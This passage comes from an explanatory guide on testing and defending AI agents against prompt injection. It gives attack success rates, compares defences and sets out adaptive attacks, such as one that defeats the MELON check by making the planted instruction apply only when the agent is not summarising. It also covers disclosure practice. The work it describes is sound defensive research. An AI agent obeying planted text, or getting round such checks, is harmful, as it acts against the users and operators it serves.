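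Attacks that worked on the strongest model, Opus 4.5, were also the most likely to work on the other models, where they succeeded 44% to 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, succeeded on Opus 4.5. A tester with a small budget should therefore start with attacks that have worked on strong models.

The definition of success matters a great deal. Participants could try an attack several times before submitting it to the judges, so 8,648 successes amount to 3.2% of attempts or 12.8% of submissions. In most scenarios the agent also had to hide what it had done. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and in about 53% of those cases its reply also passed the judges' test:

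0.16 × 0.53 ≈ 8.5%

A company worried about payments would care about the 16%, because a payment is harmful even if the agent mentions it afterwards. But participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, and real attackers rarely know that much.

### How to test an agent

A company can use the same method on its own agent. To test the email assistant, it could build a mailbox of invented messages and write 40 tasks that real users might request, such as finding an invoice or arranging a meeting. The testers place planted text only where a stranger could put it, such as the body of an incoming email. The unwanted action should resemble the agent's normal work, such as marking messages as read, so that a defence can't block it just because it looks strange.

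For each task, the testers define the harm precisely enough for a program to check, such as "the assistant marked the contract reminder as read". If the definition is vaguer, a human or a language model has to judge the result, and different judges can reach different verdicts. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark that tests agents with text planted in their tasks, a language model judged 19.6% of attack runs compromised, compared with 15.4% under fixed checks. People should review a sample of the runs on which the two methods give different results.

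Tests should use attacks from several sources. A list of known attacks takes little effort to use and gives repeatable results, but developers may have trained their models on it. Skilled people and programs can find new attacks. OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to attack other models, revising each attempt after seeing the response. On a replica of the indirect-injection competition, it succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios it had not trained on, while human testers succeeded in a small share, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026). After practising in simulation, GPT-Red also attacked a real vending machine run by an AI agent. It cut the price of one item to $0.50, got a new $100 item listed at the same price and cancelled another customer's order.

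The testers have to repeat each attack and restore the mailbox after every run. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many of the attacks failed. How many repeats are needed is a statistical question, which also arises when testers check a fix.

The testers should also measure how much useful work the agent does, because an assistant that refuses every request would have an attack success rate of zero. They run the tasks without planted text, then with it, and count how many the agent completes each time. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) reports these figures for several models facing attacks that tamper with the user's own task. DeepSeek V3.1 completed 94.4% of tasks without an attack and 79.5% under attack, and 23.2% of attacks succeeded. Some tests are stricter about what counts as a successful attack. In a human competition described in *The Attacker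 Moves Second* (2025), an attack counted only if the agent completed the user's task as well as the attacker's. This rule excludes clumsy attacks that a user would probably notice.

### Current rates, and why they are hard to compare

The table gives recent figures for planted text, except for one row on direct attacks.

| Model | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Gray Swan benchmark, September 2026 | 0.1% on one try, 1.0% within 15 |
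| Claude Fable 5.1 | Coding, against an attacker program given 200 tries per scenario | 9.26% of attempts, 31 of 40 scenarios |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's direct attacks, August 2026 | 0.05% of attempts |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect attacks, August 2026 | 3.77% of attempts |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan tracker, December 2026 | 2.3% within 15 attacks |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Gray Swan tracker, December 2026 | 64.7% |
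| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Gray Swan tracker, December 2026 | 94.3% within 15 attacks |

The Claude figures come from Anthropic's system card, a document that developers publish when they release a model to describe its abilities and risks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives the OpenAI figures. Gray Swan launched its tracker on 1 December, and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Gemini 4 did best, with Anthropic's models close behind. Albeu's *Modelet e OpenAI dhe Anthropic manipulohen më rrallë* adds the figure for Kimi.

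The table's figures of 1.0% for Fable 5.1 and 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon don't show that Fable 5.1 is safer, because they come from different releases of Gray Swan's tests, and the tests change. At Claude Opus 5's launch, the attack success rate against it was 2.0% within 15 tries, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In Anthropic's September card, the figure was 4.8%. By then the benchmark had nine new scenarios and 670 new attacks, and Anthropic had also changed how it ran the models.

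The type of task and the number of attempts can affect an attack's success more than the choice of model. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in one coding test, but that when it controlled a screen without safeguards, attackers succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200. Results also depend on the attacker. The attack program behind Fable 5.1's coding figures had trained on the same 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models, an advantage an outside attacker wouldn't have. Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller model, did far better on coding, where 0.3% of attempts succeeded.

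Safeguards make comparisons harder still. Opus 5's widely reported rate of 0% in 129 browser scenarios depended on two added layers of protection. Without them, the rate was 3.7%. In the September tests, filters for dangerous requests passed about half of Fable 5.1's coding runs to an older model, Opus 4.8. The success rate was about the same for both, so the switch doesn't seem to have improved the result, but the score reflects both models. Anthropic says that other companies' public versions may or may not include extra safeguards. It also reports that Gray Swan mislabelled some earlier runs as using no extended reasoning when the models had used it.

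Some developers publish few test results to compare. When VentureBeat reviewed four developers' safety documents in spring 2026, it found injection tests covering four kinds of agent from Anthropic, one kind each from OpenAI and Meta, and none from Google. Gray Swan's tracker is useful here because one organisation runs the tests and pays for them itself. A company deciding on a particular product should still test it with its real tools and permissions.

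### What each defence costs

The data injection experiment is the best available comparison of defences, because every defence faced the same 108 attacks with the same model, GPT-5.2.

| Defence | How it works | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Training only | The developer trains the model to resist planted commands | 49.1% |
| Input filter | A classifier scans incoming text for planted commands | 50.0% |
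| Output filter | A model checks whether each action fits the user's request | 45.4% |
| Fixed plan | The agent plans its steps before reading outside material | 40.7% |
| Random labels | Software adds an unpredictable tag to the name of each field | 28.7% |
| Two models | One model reads untrusted text, another chooses the actions | 25.0% |
| Permission rules | Software blocks actions that break a written policy | 22.2% |
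| Two models with strict tracking | Software also tracks where every piece of data came from | 0% |

The agent completed 86.5% of its ordinary tasks without added defences, 83.3% with random labels and 81.4% with permission rules. With strict tracking, it completed only 36.5%, a rate few users would accept.

**Training** inconveniences users the least. OpenAI trains GPT-Red together with defending models, which earn a reward for resisting an attack and finishing their original task, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI’s GPT-Red Automates Prompt Injection Testing to Harden GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026). One attack, which imitated the model's own reasoning, succeeded against GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time and now works on GPT-5.6 Sol less than 10% of the time. OpenAI found no loss of ability and no increase in needless refusals. The developer bears the expense, since the training used as much computing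 as some of OpenAI's largest post-training runs. Training protects less well against unfamiliar attacks. GPT-5.2's training had made it resistant to the benchmark's planted commands, but about half of the data injections still worked against it.

**Filters** are easy to add to an existing agent. Anthropic's filters for planted instructions cut the success rate of attacks on Fable 5.1 in the coding test from 9.26% to 2.05%, although the agent still failed at least once in 18 of the 40 scenarios. Filters work poorly against attacks that their makers did not anticipate. The input filter in the table caught 326 of the 935 planted commands and none of the data injections. According to Gulf News, Atlas's filters were built to catch only threats in English. The main drawback for users is false alarms. A security team whose emails discuss prompt injection would probably set off many of them.

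A related method, spotlighting, marks untrusted text so that the model can recognise it. In *Beyond Instruction Override*, spotlighting didn't reduce the number of ordinary tasks completed, but it lowered attack success only from 23.2% to 22.1% for DeepSeek V3.1 and from 11.1% to 8.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

**User confirmation** interrupts people, and it fails if they can't see what they are approving. Claude in Chrome asked before clicking, but its message left out both the button it would click and the reason. The coding agents gave reasons that looked sensible but were based on the planted facts. A better message, such as "Buy: kettle, $20, from this seller", would take its details from ordinary software instead of the model. Even then, someone who approves 50 harmless actions a day may stop reading the messages.

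**Limited permissions** work best when the agent's task doesn't need the dangerous power. In March 2026 Zenity disclosed that a calendar invitation could make Comet search a user's files and send out their contents while the user saw a normal reply, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerability that turns your AI agent against you* (2026). TechRadar's *Experts say Perplexity's AI Comet browser can be hijacked* reports that Perplexity's fix prevents the agent from opening local files, whatever text it reads, although the user can still open them. As a result, Comet's agent can no longer help with those files. Limits are less effective when the attack uses a power the agent needs. An assistant whose job is to send email can't be barred from sending it, so someone has to write detailed policies about recipients and contents and keep them up to date.

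Separating untrusted text from decisions gives the strongest protection, but many designs leave a gap. In a two-model design, one model reads the untrusted text and the other chooses actions. The acting model never sees the attacker's text, but it uses values the reading model extracted from it, so a false sender may lead it to send a reply to the attacker. Strict tracking closes this gap by labelling such values as untrusted and blocking their use in sensitive actions, but it also blocks a lot of legitimate work, because many tasks consist of reading something from outside and acting on it. Random labels are an easier but partial measure. They fail when the agent adds up a whole list, since a fake transaction still enters the total.

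A developer could apply strict tracking only to the few actions that can do serious damage. Choi and colleagues did not test this selective approach, so its effect on ordinary tasks is unknown. For Pannier's purchasing agent, strangers' reviews have to influence which dog food it chooses, but ordinary software can take the spending limit and delivery address directly from the shopper. An attacker who fools the agent can then make it buy the wrong dog food for up to $30 but can't change where it is sent.

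## Fixing a weakness and checking the fix

A spending limit caps the loss if planted text fools Pannier's purchasing agent, but it doesn't keep the agent from being fooled. Developers have stronger and weaker options too, and the table lists five kinds of fix from strongest to weakest. Its examples address an attack in which a stranger plants text in a review to make the agent charge a shopper's card.

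| Fix | Example | When it is available | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the entry point | The agent compares products without reading reviews or summaries | Design; later only by withdrawing a feature | Shoppers lose something useful |
| Limit what an attack can reach | Ordinary software sets the price limit and delivery address | Design or before release; harder afterwards | Some legitimate orders fail |
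| Raise the attacker's cost | Only people who bought the product can review it | Any time | Rich attackers can still pay |
| Detect the attack | A program flags new listings that suddenly win many agents' orders | Mostly after release, from records planned earlier | False alarms |
| Recover | Pannier refunds shoppers and rebuilds the summaries | After an attack, if the company has prepared | Some damage is permanent |

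The stronger fixes depend less on predicting what attackers will do. If the agent never reads reviews, no wording in a review can affect it, including wording nobody has thought of yet. A detector, by contrast, catches only attacks that resemble those its makers expected. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues point out in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) that developers solved SQL injection and similar older flaws by changing how programs handle all text, rather than by getting better at recognising hostile text.

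A team should start at the top of the table and move down only when a fix would burden users too much. How far down it can go depends on whether the damage is reversible. Pannier can refund a wrong order of dog food, so recovery may be enough there, but it can't take back a leaked home address, so it should not give the agent access to addresses. If removing a feature after release would disrupt customers' habits, a company can use detection while it works on a redesign. Recovery also needs preparation, because Pannier can restore last month's click log only if it kept a copy.

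Most products need several fixes at once. If two filters each stop 90% of attacks and fail independently, 1% of attacks get through (0.1 × 0.1), but 10% get through if the same attacks fool both. Anthropic therefore combines a filter on the text coming into its browser agent with another on the actions going out. Together they cut the share of attack attempts that succeed against Claude Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.08%.

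### Breaking a design before release

The best-documented case of an industry moving its testing ahead of release is Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that encrypts traffic between browsers and websites. *Reactive and Proactive Standardisation of TLS* (Paterson and van der Merwe, 2016) describes how the development cycle changed from "design-release-break-patch" for versions up to 1.2 to "design-break-fix-release" for version 1.3.

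The older cycle produced patches that failed. Van der Merwe (2018), in *An Analysis of the Transport Layer Security Protocol*, gives the example of an attack that Daniel Bleichenbacher published in 1998. A server returned a distinctive error when it decrypted a badly formatted message, so an attacker could send many altered messages and use the errors to work out a connection's secret. The protocol's designers kept the vulnerable format, apparently for compatibility with older versions, and specified that servers should hide the error. Researchers then revived the attack several times by finding other signals that revealed the same information.

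Another patch left a known, tiny timing difference that nobody thought an attacker could use. Researchers used it in 2013, and the repair took about 500 lines of new code in one widely used program. When a further attack broke a common encryption method, many sites switched to an alternative called RC4, and researchers then exploited RC4's own long-known weaknesses.

Work on TLS 1.3 began in 2014, and the designers published a series of drafts for outsiders to attack. They removed old features, including the RC4 cipher, and separated key agreement from the use of the keys, which made the protocol easier to analyse. Cremers, Horvat and colleagues modelled the tenth draft in Tamarin, a program that checks whether any sequence of messages could violate a stated goal. The draft passed, but when they added a planned feature that let a user's device prove its identity after a connection had opened,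 they found that an attacker could impersonate the user. The eleventh draft introduced the feature with a fix.

Other findings led to compromises. In one design, an attacker who gained access to a server's signing key just once could have impersonated the server for a long time. The designers required a fresh signature for every connection, which prevented this but made connections less efficient. Analysts of the eighteenth draft described how an attacker could replay data that a browser sends early to save time. The designers had never claimed that the protocol would prevent this, so they added warnings.

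Van der Merwe, who took part in the analysis, credits better tools and a change in incentives. Researchers had earned recognition mainly by breaking versions already in use, but they could now publish work on a draft while it was still easy to change.

This was possible because TLS meets two conditions that a recommender or generative model does not. First, TLS has a written specification of the permitted messages and their order, whereas Pannier's recommender gets much of its behaviour from data and changes every time the company retrains it. Second, TLS has goals that a program can check, such as keeping a connection's key secret from an attacker who controls the whole network. Nobody has defined as exactly what it means for a ranking to resist manipulation, or for a model to treat a review as information and never as an instruction.

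Parts of these products do meet both conditions. The rule that the agent may never spend more than $30 on an order is exact, and the software that enforces it can be small enough to verify. Developers can try to prove that this software is correct and rely on testing for the model. Even a proof covers only what is included in it. Researchers had published proofs about the older TLS connection procedures before others found an attack that combined several of those procedures.

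### Why the attacker must know the defence

When a defence can't be proved secure, testers have to try to break it, and they should do so with full knowledge of how it works. An attack designed with this knowledge is called an adaptive attack. A test that uses only old attacks measures resistance only to those attacks, and real attackers will change their methods when the old ones stop working.

Researchers first learned this with image recognition. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) describes how Carlini and Wagner defeated ten published methods for detecting manipulated images by designing an attack for each. Athalye and colleagues found that seven of nine defences accepted at one conference only made attacks harder to calculate, and Tramèr and colleagues later broke 13 more.

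In October 2025 Milad Nasr and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations reported the same result for language models in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They re-tested 12 published defences, some designed to stop prompt injection and others to stop jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden output from a model. The defences relied on special prompts, training on known attacks, filters, or a check whose details were supposed to stay secret.

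In every attack, the attacker repeatedly proposed texts, scored how close each came to success, and kept and revised the best ones. In some tests a program did this by calculating small changes to the text, by training an attacking model through trial and error, or by having a language model rewrite earlier attempts. The team also held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Attackers' success rates were near zero in the original reports on most of the defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

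The table shows results for agents built on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The adaptive attack was the rewriting program, which had up to 800 tries in each of 80 scenarios. The last column covers only the scenarios where it succeeded.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed attack succeeded | Adaptive attack succeeded | Median tries needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
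| Repeating the user's request | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor (filter) | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI (filter) | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| MELON (hidden check) | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| PIGuard (filter) | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

A defence can be easier to beat when the attacker has a description of how it works, as tests of MELON showed. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a request for a summary. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, MELON attributes the action to planted text. On another model, Llama 3.3, the program beat MELON in 76% of scenarios without a description of this check. When given the published description, it found texts whose instruction applied only when the agent was not summarising, and its success rate rose to 95%.

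People still did better than the program. In the 29 scenarios that both attempted, the program succeeded in 69%, while at least one participant succeeded in every scenario. But the best individual among those who tried all 29 succeeded in only 75%, so part of the human advantage came from having many people try.

The team's test conditions favoured the attackers. The attacking program could see how confident a filter was in each verdict, which few real attackers can, and it could fail hundreds of times without losing its account. The team also left out defences that set the agent's plan before it reads outside material, because planted text can't change such a plan and the attack would have failed in most of the chosen scenarios. The results are therefore evidence against defences that rely on a model or filter to recognise an attack, but they provide little evidence about limits on what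 an agent can do.

### Replies and newer tests

Narisetty and colleagues warn that developers have also tested those limits mostly with fixed attacks. They tried an adaptive attack on Progent, which blocks actions that break a written policy. Progent cut the success rate of fixed attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the adaptive attack succeeded only 2.6% of the time. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since they used one small model and one handwritten attack, which may have done worse than the fixed attacks because it was poorly designed.

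*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) supports the same conclusion. An attacking program tried to extract secrets from models in nine configurations, and every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Ordinary software that checked each answer before the user saw it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Checking for a secret is probably easier than most security tasks, though, because the developer knows in advance what to block. Developers have no such list to check against when looking for misleading product summaries.

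The newest models resist attacks much better, but how well depends on the attacker. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), eight teams of two AI agents searched for attacks, shared notes and copied each other's best attempts. In each of 100 scenarios, the agents tried to make the target model perform a harmless action unrelated to the user's request, such as recording a blood pressure reading while booking a tutor.

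When weaker Gemini models ran the attack, Gemini 4 Argon resisted in all 100 scenarios through the first 150 tries. When the attacking agents used Gemini 4 Argon itself, it resisted in 87 scenarios after 150 tries and 66 after all 320. Three leading open models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, each resisted in only one scenario.

Learning from earlier successes also made attacks much more effective. Against Gemini 3.8 Flash, the strongest attacker had failed to break 34% of scenarios after 150 tries when it used a fixed list of strategies, but only 5% when it started with an empty list and added whatever worked.

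These rates don't predict how often attackers would steal data from real users, because Kurakin and colleagues switched off Google's protections outside the model, and because a model may be more willing to perform a harmless action than to steal data. But every test of Gemini 4 Argon targeted the same model, and a developer who had tested it only with last year's attacker would have reported a perfect score.

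### What repeated attempts can show

A low success rate gives little protection if an attacker can keep trying. When attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*,

chance of at least one success in *n* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If each attempt succeeds 1% of the time, 100 attempts succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%.

Real attempts are rarely independent. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time on one try, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. Starting from 4.7%, the formula gives 38% for ten tries and 99% for 100. The formula probably overestimates because some scenarios are easy to break and others are very hard, so extra attempts on the hard ones achieve little.

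Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5 give an extreme example. When the model controlled a computer screen without added safeguards, 15 of 2,800 attack attempts (0.54%) succeeded. All 15 were in one of the 14 scenarios, where about 8% of attempts worked. Applying the formula to the average rate would wrongly give an attacker with 200 tries a 66% chance of success in every scenario. Testers should therefore report successes per scenario as well as per attempt, and fix the weak scenario first.

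A test with no successes doesn't show that the rate is zero. If the true rate were 1%, a run of 300 independent failures would have a probability of 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5%. Testers who see no successes in 300 trials can therefore rule out rates above about 1% with 95% confidence. A handy approximation is

highest plausible rate ≈ 3 / number of independent trials

so ruling out rates above 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials. If the 300 trials were really 30 attacks repeated ten times each, and the repeats always gave the same result, they would count as 30 trials and rule out only rates above about 10%. The limit also applies only to the kind of attack in the test. Three hundred failed hidden instructions reveal nothing about false sender names.

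Comparing results before and after a fix also takes care, because a drop in successful attacks can be due to chance. Suppose ten of 300 attacks on Pannier's agent succeed before a fix and four of 300 succeed afterwards. The success rate has fallen by more than half, but a difference this large would occur more than one time in 20 even if the fix did nothing. Anthropic tested safeguards for its Chrome extension with between 2,200 and 3,200 attack attempts per configuration. An older set lowered the success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 7.6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An improved set lowered it to 1.4%, a drop too large to plausibly be due to chance.

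### Making an attack unprofitable

A fix can be good enough without stopping every attack if it makes attacks cost more than they earn. *IH-Challenge* (2026) describes a test in which 127 paid workers attacked two versions of GPT-5 Mini, usually with $510 in bounties for each combination of model and task type. Extra training lowered the success rate per attempt from 1.5% to 0.4%, so the average number of attempts per success rose from about 67 to 250. If each attempt takes five minutes, a success would take about 21 hours of work instead of less than six. Automated attacks avoid that labor cost, so a developer has to redo this calculation as attack programs get cheaper.

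Pannier can use the same reasoning against the fraudster whose listing takes orders for goods that never arrive. With a sponsored slot, the fraud costs $900 and brings in $1,200. The company is considering a detector that freezes suspicious new sellers before they are paid. The fraudster's expected profit is then

(1 − share of frauds caught) × $1,200 − $900

which falls to zero when the detector catches a quarter of the frauds.

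Suppose 20 fraudsters and 5,000 honest sellers join each month, and an honest seller whose account is frozen by mistake loses $200 in sales. Pannier can choose between a lenient setting and a strict one.

| | No detector | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frauds caught | 0% | 40% | 90% |
| Honest sellers frozen | 0 | 10 (0.2%) | 100 (2%) |
| Fraudster's expected profit | $300 | −$180 | −$780 |
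| Monthly loss to honest sellers | $0 | $2,000 | $20,000 |
| Monthly loss to shoppers if fraud continues | $24,000 | $14,400 | $2,400 |
| Total monthly harm if fraud continues | $24,000 | $16,400 | $22,400 |

The strict setting catches more than twice as many frauds but does more harm overall, because honest sellers far outnumber fraudsters. If the fraudsters notice that they are losing money and leave, the lenient setting costs honest sellers $2,000 a month and the strict one $20,000. Pannier should choose the lenient setting whether or not the fraudsters leave.

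But the lenient setting has a thin margin. If the price of false accounts fell from $300 to $100, the fraud would earn $20 again. The 40% must also come from a test against fraudsters who know about the detector, since they will change their listings to avoid it. Pannier could widen the margin by paying new sellers only after delivery, which would reduce the fraudster's takings however they attract orders. None of this would deter the state that wants to frighten parents about baby formula, because it isn't trying to make a profit. The company needs limits on reach and a way to recover against that attacker.

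### Signs of a false fix

A near-zero attack success rate on a public benchmark is a warning sign if the developer doesn't report who tried to break the defence, what they knew and how many attempts they had. Nasr and colleagues found that defences with such scores were often among the easiest to break. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared fixed and adaptive attacks against a range of defences on one small model. The best fixed attack succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the best adaptive attack 41.8%.

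An evaluation that omits a defence's effect on usefulness is another warning sign. PIGuard stopped more adaptive attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro than the other defences in the table, but with it the agent completed only 39% of ordinary tasks, down from 74%. A buyer who saw only the security score might install PIGuard, and annoyed staff might then switch it off.

A fix that worked when the developer tested it may also have stopped working since. Resistance to attack doesn't reliably improve from one model to another. In Anthropic's browser tests without safeguards, attacks succeeded 0.93% of the time against Claude Sonnet 5 and 29.7% of the time against Claude Mythos 5, both with extended reasoning switched on. A company that moved its agent from Sonnet 5 to Mythos 5 without repeating its tests could have undone its earlier fixes. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards, neither model failed in any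 of the scenarios, but a company that builds its own agent may not have those safeguards.

Pannier should therefore save every attack that has worked and rerun them all whenever it changes the model, the agent's tools or the instructions around them. Rerunning old attacks shows whether an update has reintroduced a known weakness. To find new weaknesses, the company also has to give a skilled attacker the current design and enough time to study it.

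## Deciding who learns of a weakness first

Suppose the skilled attacker Pannier hired finds a new kind of review that makes the purchasing agent buy the wrong product. Pannier can fix its own agent and say nothing, but other shops use similar agents built on the same language model. The usual practice in computer security is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder privately tells those who can fix a weakness and informs the public later. This practice assumes that users are safer when researchers find and publish flaws than when researchers leave the flaws alone.

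### The case against looking

In 2004 Rescorla argued in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* that the evidence for this assumption was weak. Rescorla explained on a cryptography mailing list that intrusions can begin only after attackers find a flaw themselves or someone discloses it. Disclosure usually comes with a fix, but many people install fixes months late, and attackers exploit the flaw in the meantime. A researcher who discloses a flaw therefore accepts some attacks now to prevent others that might never have happened.

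Let *p* be the chance that attackers would otherwise find the flaw, *C*<sub>priv</sub> the damage they would do while only they knew about it, and *C*<sub>pub</sub> the damage after everyone knows. Disclosure costs *C*<sub>pub</sub>. Silence costs *p* × (*C*<sub>priv</sub> + *C*<sub>pub</sub>) on average, so disclosure reduces the damage only if

*p* × (*C*<sub>priv</sub> + *C*<sub>pub</sub>) > *C*<sub>pub</sub>

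If secret attacks would do half as much damage as public ones, *p* has to be above 1 / 1.5, or 67%. If they would do ten times as much, 9% is enough.

To estimate *p*, Rescorla examined 1,391 flaws in a public database to see whether programs were running out of them. The fewer flaws a program has, the more likely it is that two people searching it will find the same one. On the interpretation most favourable to bug-hunting, half of the flaws would be found in about two and a half years, but the data were also consistent with no depletion at all. Rescorla concluded that some of the effort spent on finding flaws might be better spent on improving patching and recovery.

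The argument has two limits. Rescorla applied it to routine discoveries of familiar kinds of flaw and accepted that research into new kinds may well be worthwhile. Much of the testing of recommenders and agents is research of that sort. Rescorla also modeled secret attacks as small. When Rescorla discussed the paper on the mailing list, Birger Toedtmann objected that it left out automated, large-scale attacks, which let a small group attack many machines before anyone notices. The objection is stronger now that attackers can use AI agents.

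### How often two people find the same flaw

A year later Ozment, in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, looked for direct evidence. Microsoft's security bulletins sometimes credit more than one finder for a flaw, so Ozment checked the finders' reports or wrote to them to make sure they had worked separately. Of the 182 flaws that Microsoft credited outsiders with finding between 2002 and 2004, 14 (7.7%) had been found independently by two or three people while the company was preparing a fix. Ozment also found signs that an old release of the operating system OpenBSD was running out of flaws, although later work with more data showed a slower decline.

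Two larger studies followed in 2017. For *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) obtained data from a private group on more than 200 exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) that the group had collected over 14 years. For *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) searched the bug records of Chrome, Firefox, Android and the encryption library OpenSSL for flaws that two different parties had reported.

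| Study | Flaws | Share that someone else also found |
|---|---|---|
| Ozment | 182 in Microsoft products | 7.7% while Microsoft prepared a fix |
| Ablon and Bogart | More than 200 held by a private group | 0.9% in 90 days, 5.8% in a year, 40% over 14 years |
| Herr and colleagues | More than 2,600 in four products | 12.7% overall, from 10.8% for Chrome to 21.9% for Android |

The 2017 studies probably got different results because different people were looking for the flaws. Ablon and Bogart suggest that private groups want different flaws than public bug-hunters do and use different methods to find them. Automatic testing software tends to find flaws that a person reading the code would miss, and vice versa. Rediscoveries are also hard to count accurately. Herr and colleagues had to revise the first version of their paper because some apparent rediscoveries in Chrome were duplicates that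 Google's testing software had generated, or repeat reports from one person.

All three studies undercount because their records omit criminals who find a flaw and keep quiet about it. The studies are still evidence against Rescorla's most extreme case, in which *p* is close to zero, but they don't show that *p* is high enough to justify disclosing every flaw.

### How long a company can keep a flaw private

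A yearly rate of rediscovery can be converted into the risk of a private repair. If the rate is steady,

chance that attackers find the flaw within *t* days = 1 − (1 − yearly chance)<sup>*t*/365</sup>

If the chance that someone else finds a weakness is 6% a year, close to Ablon and Bogart's figure, a company that takes 90 days to fix it runs a risk of about 1.5% that someone else finds it in that time. At 60% a year, the risk is about 20%, and the company would have to finish the fix in six days to bring it back to 1.5%.

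The 60% is an assumption. The three datasets end by 2017, before AI models could audit large programs, so they can't show today's rate. There is good reason to expect the rate to rise, because Ozment listed similar tools among the causes of rediscovery, and defenders and attackers can now use the same few models on the same code. Ozment also noted that a newly discovered type of target attracts many researchers. For example, researchers published 22 flaws in graphics libraries between August and October 2004.

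AI could also lower the rate at which separate searchers find the same flaw. If a model finds thousands of flaws in a program that contains hundreds of thousands, two searchers may rarely find the same one. A company can roughly estimate its own rate by tracking how often separate outsiders report the same flaw and how many days apart their reports arrive.

The formula probably understates the danger in the first weeks. In the data from Chrome and Android, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. For Chrome, that means at least 6% of all flaws (0.6 × 10.8%) were found again within a month, far more than if rediscoveries were spread evenly at 10.8% a year. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, went unnoticed for about two years until two teams found it within days of each other.

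Attackers then need time to turn a flaw into a working exploit. The private group took a median of 22 days and finished 71% of its exploits within a month. Those figures are for skilled people working up to 2016, and a capable AI model could shorten the work considerably. That would make slow installation of fixes riskier, because attackers can use a published fix to locate the flaw.

Deadlines are the traditional way to prevent delays in fixing a weakness. Ozment describes a CERT Coordination Center policy that gave software makers 45 days before publication, with extensions for difficult repairs. Ozment also cites economic research which found that immediate publication makes companies release fixes faster but also increases attacks. A short deadline suits a weakness that others will soon find, provided the company can repair it in time.

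### The PHP patches of October 2026

On 21 October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had reported the flaws after auditing the code with OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (2026). Word of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers would use AI to exploit them before they were fixed. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026).

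By 26 October, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026).

Five days without a visible attack are weak evidence that the leak did no harm, because exploits can take longer to build and a careful intruder may go unnoticed for months. It is also unclear how much the leak itself mattered, since the official release would have given attackers much of the same information. Anyone can compare PHP's code before and after a fix. Rescorla had already pointed out that developers of open-source programs can hardly ever fix a flaw without revealing it.

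The sites that limited access were able to act before installing the fix. A company can prepare such measures in advance, so that a leak doesn't force it to choose between staying exposed and shutting down. Pannier, for example, could build a switch that stops its agent from reading reviews. Shoppers would get worse advice for a few days, but the shop would stay open while engineers worked on a proper repair.

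### Weaknesses that no patch removes

The PHP developers could remove the flaws by changing the code, but many other weaknesses have no comparable fix. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) warns AI researchers against adopting the publication rules of software security, where patches are often ready in weeks, remove the flaw completely and reach users automatically.

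A method published in 2003 lets someone work out a building's master key from any one of its ordinary keys. The researcher who found it wrote that no simple countermeasure fully prevented the attack, short of giving up master keys. Thousands of offices and hotels would have had to change their locks to be safe, but a burglar with an ordinary key could use the method after reading the paper.

Shevlane and Dafoe compare how publishing a finding helps attackers with how it helps defenders. It helps attackers little if they already have the knowledge or could easily get it, or if they lack the skill to use it. The attackers who gain most can apply a finding but couldn't have made it themselves. Publication helps defenders if they didn't already know about the problem, if an effective remedy exists, and if those who need the remedy can afford to adopt it. Research meant for defenders can also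 help attackers. For example, a paper on how to detect fake accounts shows the people who run them what to avoid.

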